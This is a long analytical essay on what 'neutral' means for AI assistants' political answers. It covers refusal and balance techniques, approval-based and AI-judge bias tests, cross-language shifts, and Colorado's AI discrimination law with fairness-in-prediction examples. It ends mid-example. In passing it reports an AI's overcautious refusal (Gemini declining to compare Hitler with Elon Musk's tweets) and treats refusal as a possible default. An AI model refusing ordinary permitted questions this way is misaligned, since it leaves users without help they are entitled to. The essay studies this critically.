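An assistant's refusal to answer resembles the father's decision to stay out of the quarrel. Where assisted dying is illegal, people who want change have to persuade others, while their opponents only need the law to stay as it is. A refusal may therefore help the opponents. In the Netherlands, where the practice is legal, the same refusal may help its supporters. A developer whose assistant refuses worldwide would then help different sides in different countries.

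The debate over assisted dying has more than two sides, so a two-sided summary has to combine some of them. Oregon allows assisted dying only for people whom doctors expect to live six months or less, while Dutch law doesn't require the patient to be close to death. If an assistant gives one paragraph each to opponents, supporters of the Oregon rule and supporters of the Dutch rule, two thirds of its answer favours legalization. If it combines the supporters into one side, they get half. Iwasa makes a similar point with numbers. If one person wants −4 of something and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is five away from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from what all three want.

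Even with two agreed sides, somebody has to decide what to equalise. Patten compares neutral treatment to a philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money and accepts that one may do better with it. An answer has no single quantity like money to divide equally. Supporters of assisted dying can state their central claim, that people should control their own deaths, in one sentence. Opponents who fear indirect pressure on disabled people may need a paragraph to explain how it would work. Giving each side the same number of words would therefore favour the supporters, while giving each the same number of arguments might favour the side with the best single argument. A developer could instead ask people on both sides to rate the answer, but this would measure their approval rather than whether the answer treated them equally.

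Suppose 70% of the public favours legalization and 30% opposes it. An answer that gave supporters 70% of the space would treat citizens equally, because each person's opinion would get the same share. But it would favour the supporters' side and might make their majority larger. It would also depend on which population the developer polled, so an assistant that used worldwide opinion could give a Dutch user a very different answer from one that used Dutch opinion.

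Experts on assisted dying, like climate scientists, have authority over the facts, such as how often predictions of six months to live are wrong, but not over whether a competent adult may choose death. Their moral opinions may also differ by profession. Suppose 40% of doctors and 75% of academic ethicists favour legalization. The developer would have to decide which group's opinions deserved more weight.

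### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that it is impossible in theory. They say an assistant can't avoid taking some kind of position, and that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. In their view, the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are also opinions, and inaction helps the stronger side. They also argue that nobody can verify that an answer is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles they identify are that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model whose answers are neutral on average can still give a biased one.

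They conclude that developers should instead approximate neutrality, and propose eight ways to do so. Four apply to single answers, three to an assistant's overall behaviour, and one to all the assistants on the market.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users can't mistake it for an opinion | Users may not get information they need |
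| Answer | Avoidance | The assistant offers related facts instead of an answer | Users learn something, at little risk | It can confuse users, and a fact can look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The assistant presents all reasonable views | Users get the fullest picture | Answers are long, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | The assistant labels a biased answer as biased | Users can allow for the bias | The answer may persuade them anyway |
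| Assistant | Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats all users, and comparable politicians, alike | Everyone gets consistent information | It can't adapt to what a user wants |
| Assistant | Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's own leanings | Users get answers that suit them | It may reinforce what they already think |
| Assistant | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's leanings and their likely sources | Users can choose an assistant knowingly | The leanings remain |
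| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leanings compete | Users have a choice of viewpoints | Answers conflict, and some assistants may spread falsehoods |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, based on their own judgment rather than measurements. No technique passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on users' control.

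They also tested which of the four answer-level techniques existing models used. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1, are now long out of date, but the test's design is still instructive. The researchers first decided what kind of answer each question deserved. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions. GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time, while R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers. They wanted a direct answer on statements based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was marked down for presenting several viewpoints on 68.8% of these.

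Fisher and colleagues had to decide which questions called for balance before they could test for it. They describe these choices as subjective, and the one about human rights is open to dispute. The Declaration condemns slavery and torture, but it also says that everyone has a right to periodic holidays with pay, which no US federal law guarantees. A direct "yes" to paid holidays would please one side of a current American dispute.

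### Does "never perfect" mean "no baseline"?

Perfect neutrality can serve as a baseline even if no answer achieves it, provided we can say what it would be and which of two answers comes closer. We can do this with circles, though nobody has ever drawn a perfect one. The technical obstacles that Fisher and colleagues describe, such as biased raters and random variation, make a neutral answer hard to produce, but they don't show that "neutral answer" has no meaning. Critics of the FTC therefore can't cite those obstacles as proof that there is no baseline for a company to depart from.

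The theoretical arguments would be more damaging if they succeeded, but each rules out only some kinds of neutrality. Inaction does help the stronger side, but this rules out only neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up on. Hidden intentions make neutrality of aim hard to verify, but a tester can count the arguments an assistant gives for each side without knowing anyone's intentions. A moderate opinion is still an opinion, but an assistant that accurately describes two opposing views has not endorsed the midpoint between them.

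Patten has a good answer to the complaint that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. He treats neutrality as a limited policy that people adopt for non-neutral reasons. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. Likewise, a developer can decline to take sides on assisted dying because it values users' independence. Someone who thinks people should defer to religious leaders would reject that policy, but could still see that the AI's answer gave both sides equal room. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar, that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

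Their own remedy is more open to objection. They rely on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that the state can't even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only after someone has fixed a baseline. Raz titled the relevant part of his chapter "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", and the word "strict" leaves room for lesser degrees.

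The eight techniques for approximating neutrality do not all approximate the same thing. Uniform neutrality gives every user the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives each user an answer that suits their politics, so moving an assistant towards one moves it away from the other. Fisher and colleagues define fairness as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, which is nearly their definition of neutrality. Yet they rate reflective neutrality and both forms of transparency as failing on fairness. Those three may be good policies, but it is hard to see how they approximate impartiality.

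The target for diversity is also doubtful. Formally, Fisher and colleagues require the variance of the assistants' answers to exceed a threshold. Three assistants that score −10, −6 and −2 on a left–right scale have the same variance as three that score −4, 0 and 4, although every assistant in the first group is on the left. To rule out the first group, one would have to define the centre of the scale.

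Even when the target is definite, it can be unclear what counts as close to it. Iwasa suggests that a state whose three citizens want it to provide −4, 1 and 6 could approximate neutrality by providing 1,000. Its distances from their wishes would be 1,004, 999 and 994, which differ by only about 1%. But the gap between the largest and smallest distance would be ten, whereas it would be five if the state provided 1. So 1,000 is more neutral than 1 if we compare the distances by ratio, but less neutral if we compare them by difference. A refusal to answer is a little like providing 1,000, since it treats everyone alike by giving nobody what they asked for.

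*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that these conflicts needn't prevent developers from building responsible systems. That is reasonable advice for a developer, who can measure several kinds of neutrality and publish all the results. But a regulator that accuses a company of distorting an answer must reach a single verdict, so it has to choose between measures that give conflicting results.

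Different kinds of neutrality sometimes agree on which of two answers is less neutral. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare the justice of two arrangements without knowing what a perfectly just one would be, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest. Suppose a company that favours assisted dying secretly tells its assistant to give the supporters' best arguments and the opponents' worst. The instruction has a partisan aim and treats the sides unequally by any sensible measure, so the FTC could call the answers less neutral than before without describing a perfectly neutral one. If the company had instead secretly replaced two-sided summaries with refusals, the FTC could say that users were getting less help, but it would have to choose a kind of neutrality before calling the refusals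 less neutral.

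## Do people on opposing sides approve of the same answers?

Under the fifth candidate for a baseline, an answer is neutral if people who disagree about the question all approve of it. A developer that can't settle what equal treatment means could use this test instead, because a survey can measure approval even if philosophers never agree on what balance is.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this idea furthest. He took it from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write about a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the article presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with each other. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) turns this into a rule called maximum equal approval, under which the neutral answer is the one with the highest level of approval that all sides can share equally.

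Stray rejected two simpler goals. An assistant trained never to change anyone's political opinions would have to hide any persuasive fact or argument. Requiring every statement to be true wouldn't be enough, because a selection of true facts can mislead, as with the murder figures earlier.

### Choosing an answer from two sets of ratings

Suppose a developer has six possible answers to the question "Should the government tighten gun laws?" and asks supporters and opponents of tighter laws which ones they approve of.

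| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for tighter laws | 80% | 35% |
| Gives both cases, then recommends tighter laws | 74% | 50% |
| Gives both cases and recommends nothing | 66% | 64% |
| Mentions both cases vaguely | 55% | 54% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 30% | 30% |
| Argues against tighter laws | 33% | 78% |

The developer first discards any answer if another answer pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. This removes the vague answer and the refusal, because both supporters and opponents prefer the answer that gives both cases and recommends nothing. The four remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, where switching from one answer to another pleases one side more and the other side less. The developer then picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.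 That is the answer that recommends nothing, which has a gap of two points. The refusal has no gap, but the developer has already discarded it because both sides dislike it.

With thousands of slightly different wordings, the frontier would be close to a continuous curve and would cross the line of equal approval exactly once. With only a few answers, there may be none that both sides approve of equally, and the way of measuring the gap can matter. Suppose the frontier had just two answers, one approved by 72% of supporters and 58% of opponents, the other by 50% and 60%. The second has the smaller gap, but choosing it would lower approval by 22 points among supporters and raise it by two among opponents. A developer who maximised the lower of the two figures would choose the first.

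### What 7,434 Americans approved of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control, deportation, the death penalty and a carbon tax. For each issue, they chose one survey question to define the two sides. They also collected ten questions per issue, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction, and adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts.

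Each question got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

The 7,434 participants, recruited online in the United States, each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements. Five covered whether they approved of the answer and whether it was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. The other two covered whether they trusted the model and wanted to use it again. The ratings of the answers were so closely correlated that Stray and colleagues mostly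 report approval alone, on a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary reply | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary reply | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
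| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides rated the balanced answers almost identically. These answers were on the Pareto frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12. On average, participants rated answers favoring their own side only about 0.06 higher than the balanced ones. On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

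Those scores are on a scale where 0.50 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved, and 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval. The study compares kinds of answer more reliably than individual answers, because each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 readers. That is nine or ten from each side if the sides were equally large, which is too few to say which wording is best.

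Grok's ordinary replies show why equal averages aren't enough. The gap between the sides was only 0.01, but Grok reached the frontier on just one issue. On the others, some other kind of answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one. The average gap was also small partly because opposite leans cancelled out. Liberals liked Grok's answers on abortion more than conservatives did, while the reverse was true for deportation.

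Abortion was the hardest test of the balanced format. Opponents of legal abortion rated the balanced answers 26% lower than answers that argued their own side. Stray and colleagues rule out bias in the balanced answers because both sides always got a paragraph, and conclude that these participants objected to seeing the other side at all. Some people clearly do object to that, such as the participant who complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But giving each side a paragraph doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, and GPT 5.4 may have written a weaker case against legal abortion than its opponents would have made.

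Another result suggests that individual readers are poor judges of neutrality when they already agree with an answer. Participants' fairness ratings for answers that argued their own side and for balanced answers differed by at most 2%. The method therefore depends on asking both sides, and would fail if a developer surveyed only its own customers and most of them leaned one way.

### Seeing slant, and seeing hostility

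In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans whether AI answers were slanted, not whether they approved of them. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people anonymous answers side by side and asked which party each favoured. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

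*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model that had been told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Across the study, instructions like this made answers seem less slanted, and people trusted those answers more.

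Both studies suggest that the sides can agree to a useful extent, but an older experiment suggests the opposite. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. Researchers have found this many times since and call it the hostile media effect.

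Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations. Each group of students recalled more negative references to its own side, and the groups had different ideas of what fair coverage would look like. A student who believes one side is plainly in the wrong will think a report that treats both sides equally is too kind to that side. More knowledgeable partisans saw more bias, so surveying only well-informed people might make agreement harder to find.

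If people reacted to AI answers this way, even the best answer would get poor ratings from both sides. In 2025 Stray thought that an answer about whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. Later results on American issues were much better. In the slant survey, Democrats said that most models favoured their own party, which contradicts the simplest version of the effect. But Republicans saw more of a slant in the same answers, as the effect would predict.

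One likely reason for the difference is how much people cared. Vallone and colleagues chose students committed to one side of a war, while a general sample of Americans includes many with only mild opinions about a carbon tax. Maximum equal approval may therefore work worst on the questions that cause the most trouble. Equal hostility wouldn't show that an answer was neutral either, since a careless, inaccurate answer can also annoy everyone.

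### How developers and experts score neutrality

Surveys of this size are expensive, so developers mostly use AI models as judges. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

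- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, but most requests have nothing to do with politics, so we can't tell much from this figure about how ChatGPT handles the ones that do.

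Anthropic judges answers in pairs. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, a tester asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. If the first request gets three full paragraphs and the second gets a few bullet points, the model hasn't been even-handed. Anthropic also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses. In November 2025, Anthropic gave even-handedness scores of 97% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% to Grok 4, 95% to Claude Opus 4.1, 94% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% to GPT-5 and 66% to Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

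Hall objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the public won't trust companies to grade themselves, and that AI judges often disagree with people about which answers are slanted. AI judges also disagree with one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's and finds that they differ most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

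Hall has since helped to build a test based on expert judgment, described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the evaluation company Forum AI. His co-authors include Jillian Fisher, whose eight techniques for approximating neutrality appeared earlier. The team interviewed experts in journalism, intelligence, law, economics and other fields about how they would judge AI answers to political questions. The experts thought that the right standard depends on the kind of request. If a user asks for an argument for one side, a neutral assistant should supply it rather than refuse. If a question contains a false premise, the assistant should correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks what the government should do, the assistant should present the main positions without steering the user towards one. It also should not call a matter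 complex just to disguise a one-sided answer.

Two more experts separately applied these standards to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less, at 0.65, about which way the failing answers leaned. An AI judge calibrated on expert labels reproduced the experts' verdicts fairly well. These results show that different people can apply the standards consistently, but not that the standards are neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and that another panel might have done so.

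The tests differ most clearly in how they treat refusals.

| Test | Who judges | What counts as neutral | How a refusal fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | People on each side of the issue | The sides' approval is as high and as equal as possible | Badly, if both sides prefer another answer |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Americans comparing answers | People don't see the answer as favouring a party | It could pass, because it may show no slant |
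| OpenAI | GPT-5 | The answer avoids five faults | It is a fault unless there is a valid reason |
| Anthropic | Claude | Opposite requests get equally good help | Anthropic counts refusals separately |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | An AI judge calibrated on experts' verdicts | The answer meets the standard for that kind of request | It fails if the user asked for one side's case |

The tests can also give different results for a substantive answer. Suppose a user asks for an essay against legal abortion and gets a persuasive one. It passes the experts' test, and it passes Anthropic's if the opposite request gets an equally good essay. But people who support legal abortion would probably rate it poorly, so it would be far from maximum equal approval.

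The tests largely agree about OpenAI. Its models seemed the most slanted in the 2025 survey, GPT 5.4 had the largest gap between the sides in the 2026 one, and GPT-5 came second to last on Anthropic's test. Grok's results are much less consistent. It did well on Anthropic's test and its average gap in the 2026 study was almost zero, but people rated it the most left-leaning of the major models when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their survey in late summer 2025. Most of these tests used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

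Small choices in a test's design can also greatly affect its results. For the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to the leading models and limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure and OpenAI's 0.01% could both be correct, because they measure different failures in different sets of answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged,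 when it published its test, that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

### The same question in another language

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions in English. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and AI regulation. They asked each model to write ten passages supporting a stance on each topic, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, in each language. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, and used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. They call the average position of the neutral passages the model's neutral point.

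The neutral point moved with the language on every topic. Among the differences that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model, 62% involved the language, 26% the topic alone and 12% the model. The models tended to move in the same way, so a user can't avoid these shifts by switching to another company's assistant. No language was consistently to one side, and two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another. A developer therefore couldn't apply the same correction for Thai or Spanish on every topic.

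These percentages cover only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mostly from differences in how the researchers worded the requests. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence of where a model stands. The researchers also used only one translation of each phrase, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of their translators' choices. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

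Another limitation of the method is that each model supplied its own two extremes in each language, so the neutral point could move because the extremes moved. If a model's case for immigration was more cautious in Greek than in English, an identical neutral passage would sit closer to the favourable end in Greek. The study shows that the position of a model's neutral answer relative to its two extremes varies by language. It doesn't show which language has the right middle, and there is no neutral language in which to check.

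Amayuelas and colleagues also applied Anthropic's method to 12,318 pairs of passages, giving the most recent even-handedness results for a wide range of models. Their AI judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. When three judges from different developers graded the same pairs, they passed between 85.9% and 97.2% of them, a wider spread than that among the top five models in Anthropic's own results. All three judges found the most unevenness on gender, immigration and climate change, and it usually favoured the side arguing for the policy or group in question. A good score in English alone is weak evidence of neutrality for a company that serves both English and Spanish speakers in the United States.

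### Can approval reward evasion or falsehood?

A developer that wants approval from everyone may be tempted to have its assistant say as little as possible. Maximum equal approval gives some protection against this, because it ranks a substantive answer above an empty one when both sides prefer it. Participants in the 2026 study criticised generic talking points, and some praised answers for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing. But people also seem to like some hedging. In the 2025 survey, the answers that seemed less slanted used more words such as "complex" and "careful". A policy of offending nobody can lead to answers like one Hall recalls from 2024, when Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more.

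A more serious problem is that both sides may approve of a false answer. Suppose supporters and opponents of tighter gun laws all believe that the murder rate is rising when it is falling. An answer that corrects them may please neither side, so a developer seeking equal approval would do better to leave the mistake uncorrected. Stray and colleagues reply that each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, so seeking joint approval should make answers more accurate. They present this as a hypothesis for later research. It is plausible for falsehoods that help one side and that the other can recognise, but neither side would object to errors that both share or that only a specialist would notice.

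A developer could require accuracy first and use approval only to choose among accurate answers. That seems the best way to use the method, and it fits Stray and colleagues' decision to study disputes about values. But the developer would then need another standard for the facts and someone to decide which facts are settled.

### Who counts as a side?

The result also depends on how the researchers divide people. In the 2026 study, people who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases were on the same side as those who wanted it legal in most. Suppose that out of 100 supporters, 60 say "most cases" and 80% of them approve of an answer, while 40 say "all cases" and 40% of them approve. Overall, 64% of supporters approve. If 64% of opponents do too, the two sides approve equally. But if a researcher treats "all cases" as a third side, there is a 40-point gap between that side and the "most cases"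 side.

Stray and colleagues suggest using data to identify the sides. In one method, a researcher selects k positions so that any group with similar views is represented if it makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would qualify. This reduces the researcher's discretion somewhat, but the researcher still has to choose the number of positions, how to measure similarity and which population to survey. The choice of population can matter most. For example, a survey of voters in South Carolina in 1850 would have left out every enslaved person.

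The method also counts positions by how many people hold them, however weak their reasons, so it is vulnerable to manufactured controversies, as the behavioural criterion is. Stray accepts this for most political disputes. He argues that we owe fairness to people, not their ideas, and that a large group shut out of normal politics may turn against democracy. This is a reasonable political argument for including unpopular groups in a debate, but someone who rejected it would have no reason to call the resulting answer neutral.

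Equal approval can also favour whichever side is harder to please. Suppose an answer presents both cases equally well, but opponents of a policy distrust AI in general, so 70% of supporters approve of it and only 50% of opponents. To close the gap, the developer has to move the answer towards the opponents' view until, say, 59% of each side approves. Average ratings of the balanced answers in the 2026 study differed by only 0.01, so distrust had no such effect there overall. But participants had nothing to gain by withholding approval, whereas organised groups would have a reason to do so if companies adjusted their assistants according to these surveys.

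### Agreement in one country

All the participants in both surveys were in the United States, and several of the 20 issues are much less divisive elsewhere. Americans disagree about whether the government should make sure everyone has health coverage, while in Britain all the main parties support a public health service. An answer that gives equal space to both American positions might satisfy Americans and strike most British users as oddly favourable to a fringe view. Neither group's reaction would show which country has the right policy.

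Stray explicitly rejects objectivity as a goal for answers to controversial questions. He and his colleagues justify their definition by its purpose of giving people who disagree a source of information they can all trust. On that view, differences in the neutral answer between countries are not a defect, just as a mediator in one dispute needn't be acceptable to the parties in another.

This reply saves the method but limits how the FTC could use it. If a company promised that its assistant's answers would be about equally acceptable to Americans on both sides of an issue, a survey could show whether it had kept the promise. GPT 5.4's ordinary replies, at 0.60 and 0.72, would cast doubt on such a promise. But the survey wouldn't show that those replies were less accurate than the balanced ones.

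## Does correcting a prediction for group disparities make it less true?

A survey can show whether opposing sides accept an answer, but not whether the answer is accurate. Accuracy is easier to check when an AI system makes predictions, because we can later count how often it was right, so accurate prediction is an attractive sixth candidate for a baseline. By this standard, a system is distorted if its predictions are consistently too high or too low.

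The FTC's main legal example is a law Colorado passed against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The FTC fears that such laws push companies to make their systems' predictions less accurate so that different groups get more equal results.

### What Colorado required

In May 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed the state's first AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, education, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". Each business also had to assess each system's risks at least once a year, tell people when it was using one, and give them reasons for unfavorable decisions.

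The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, can occur even when everyone faces the same rule. For example, a minimum height of six feet for security guards would exclude far more women than men.

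*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order that led to the FTC's proposal, singles out this definition. In it, President Trump warns that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact". He omits the word "unlawful", which precedes that phrase in the law's definition. The omission matters because US law doesn't forbid every disparity. An employer can usually defend a test that screens out more members of one group by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that uses an accurate predictor of job performance therefore has a defence that it would lack if the predictor were inaccurate.

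In its announcement, the FTC says the Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models to advance the state's ideological objectives. The Act didn't tell companies to change any particular output, so the argument has to be about incentives. According to Arnold & Porter, the apparent concern is that a developer facing liability for disparate impact may constrain its system's outputs to reduce the risk.

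By the time the FTC published its draft, Colorado had already replaced the Act. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), the state had postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI sued in April, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the Act compelled developers to discriminate. On 27 April, PPC Land reports, a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

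Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Instead, a business must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, let them correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The right to correct data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so a rejected applicant can't use it to demand a better score.

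The FTC says in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns". It objects to a section that may make a developer liable for unlawful discrimination if a customer uses the developer's system as intended and the system materially influences the decision. But that section relies on existing state anti-discrimination law, which applied to employers and landlords long before they used AI. If this kind of liability forces companies to produce false results, the FTC's objection applies to anti-discrimination law in general. The FTC could reply that developers are more likely than employers to overcorrect, because developers can't see how each customer uses a score.

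### Corrections that make a system more accurate

US hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

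The software didn't use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software therefore ranked Black patients as less needy than equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the developer tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the disparity in illness fell by 84%.

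The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and the new scores did that better, although someone who saw only the scores might have accused the developer of raising Black patients' scores for ideological reasons. The new scores may well have predicted cost slightly worse, so whether the change made the software more accurate depends on what the software was supposed to predict.

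The ACLU describes a similar fault at LinkedIn, where a recommendation algorithm favoured men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

A system can also predict the right thing but do so less accurately for some groups. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, cites a National Academies report which found that some facial recognition is less accurate for women and for Black and Asian people. Such gaps can be fixed, as tests of related software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph show. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that Microsoft's version misclassified 21% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini tested a newer version for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women was below 2%, and no other group's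 had risen.

The FTC has treated unequal accuracy as a harm to consumers. In December 2023 it announced that it would ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. It alleged that the chain's system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and more often in largely Black and Asian areas.

These cases show that correcting for a group disparity doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* overgeneralizes when it says that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less". The hospital and photo software had mistakes to fix, whereas a disparity can remain even when a system predicts the right thing and its predictions are equally reliable for every group.

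### Corrections that exchange one error for another

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of the scores that some US courts use to assess defendants. Her result applies to any system that sorts people into two classes. Suppose a company sells landlords software that flags applicants who are likely to fall behind on their rent. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group of applicants:

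- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who would fall behind.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would fall behind.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who would fall behind whom the software fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who would pay on time whom the software flags anyway.

Chouldechova showed that these are always related as follows:

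FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 2,000 younger and 2,000 older people apply for homes. Half of the younger applicants would fall behind on payments, but only a fifth of the older ones would. Software predicts who will fall behind. In both age groups, 80% of the applicants it flags would fall behind (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 30% of those who would (an FNR of 0.3).

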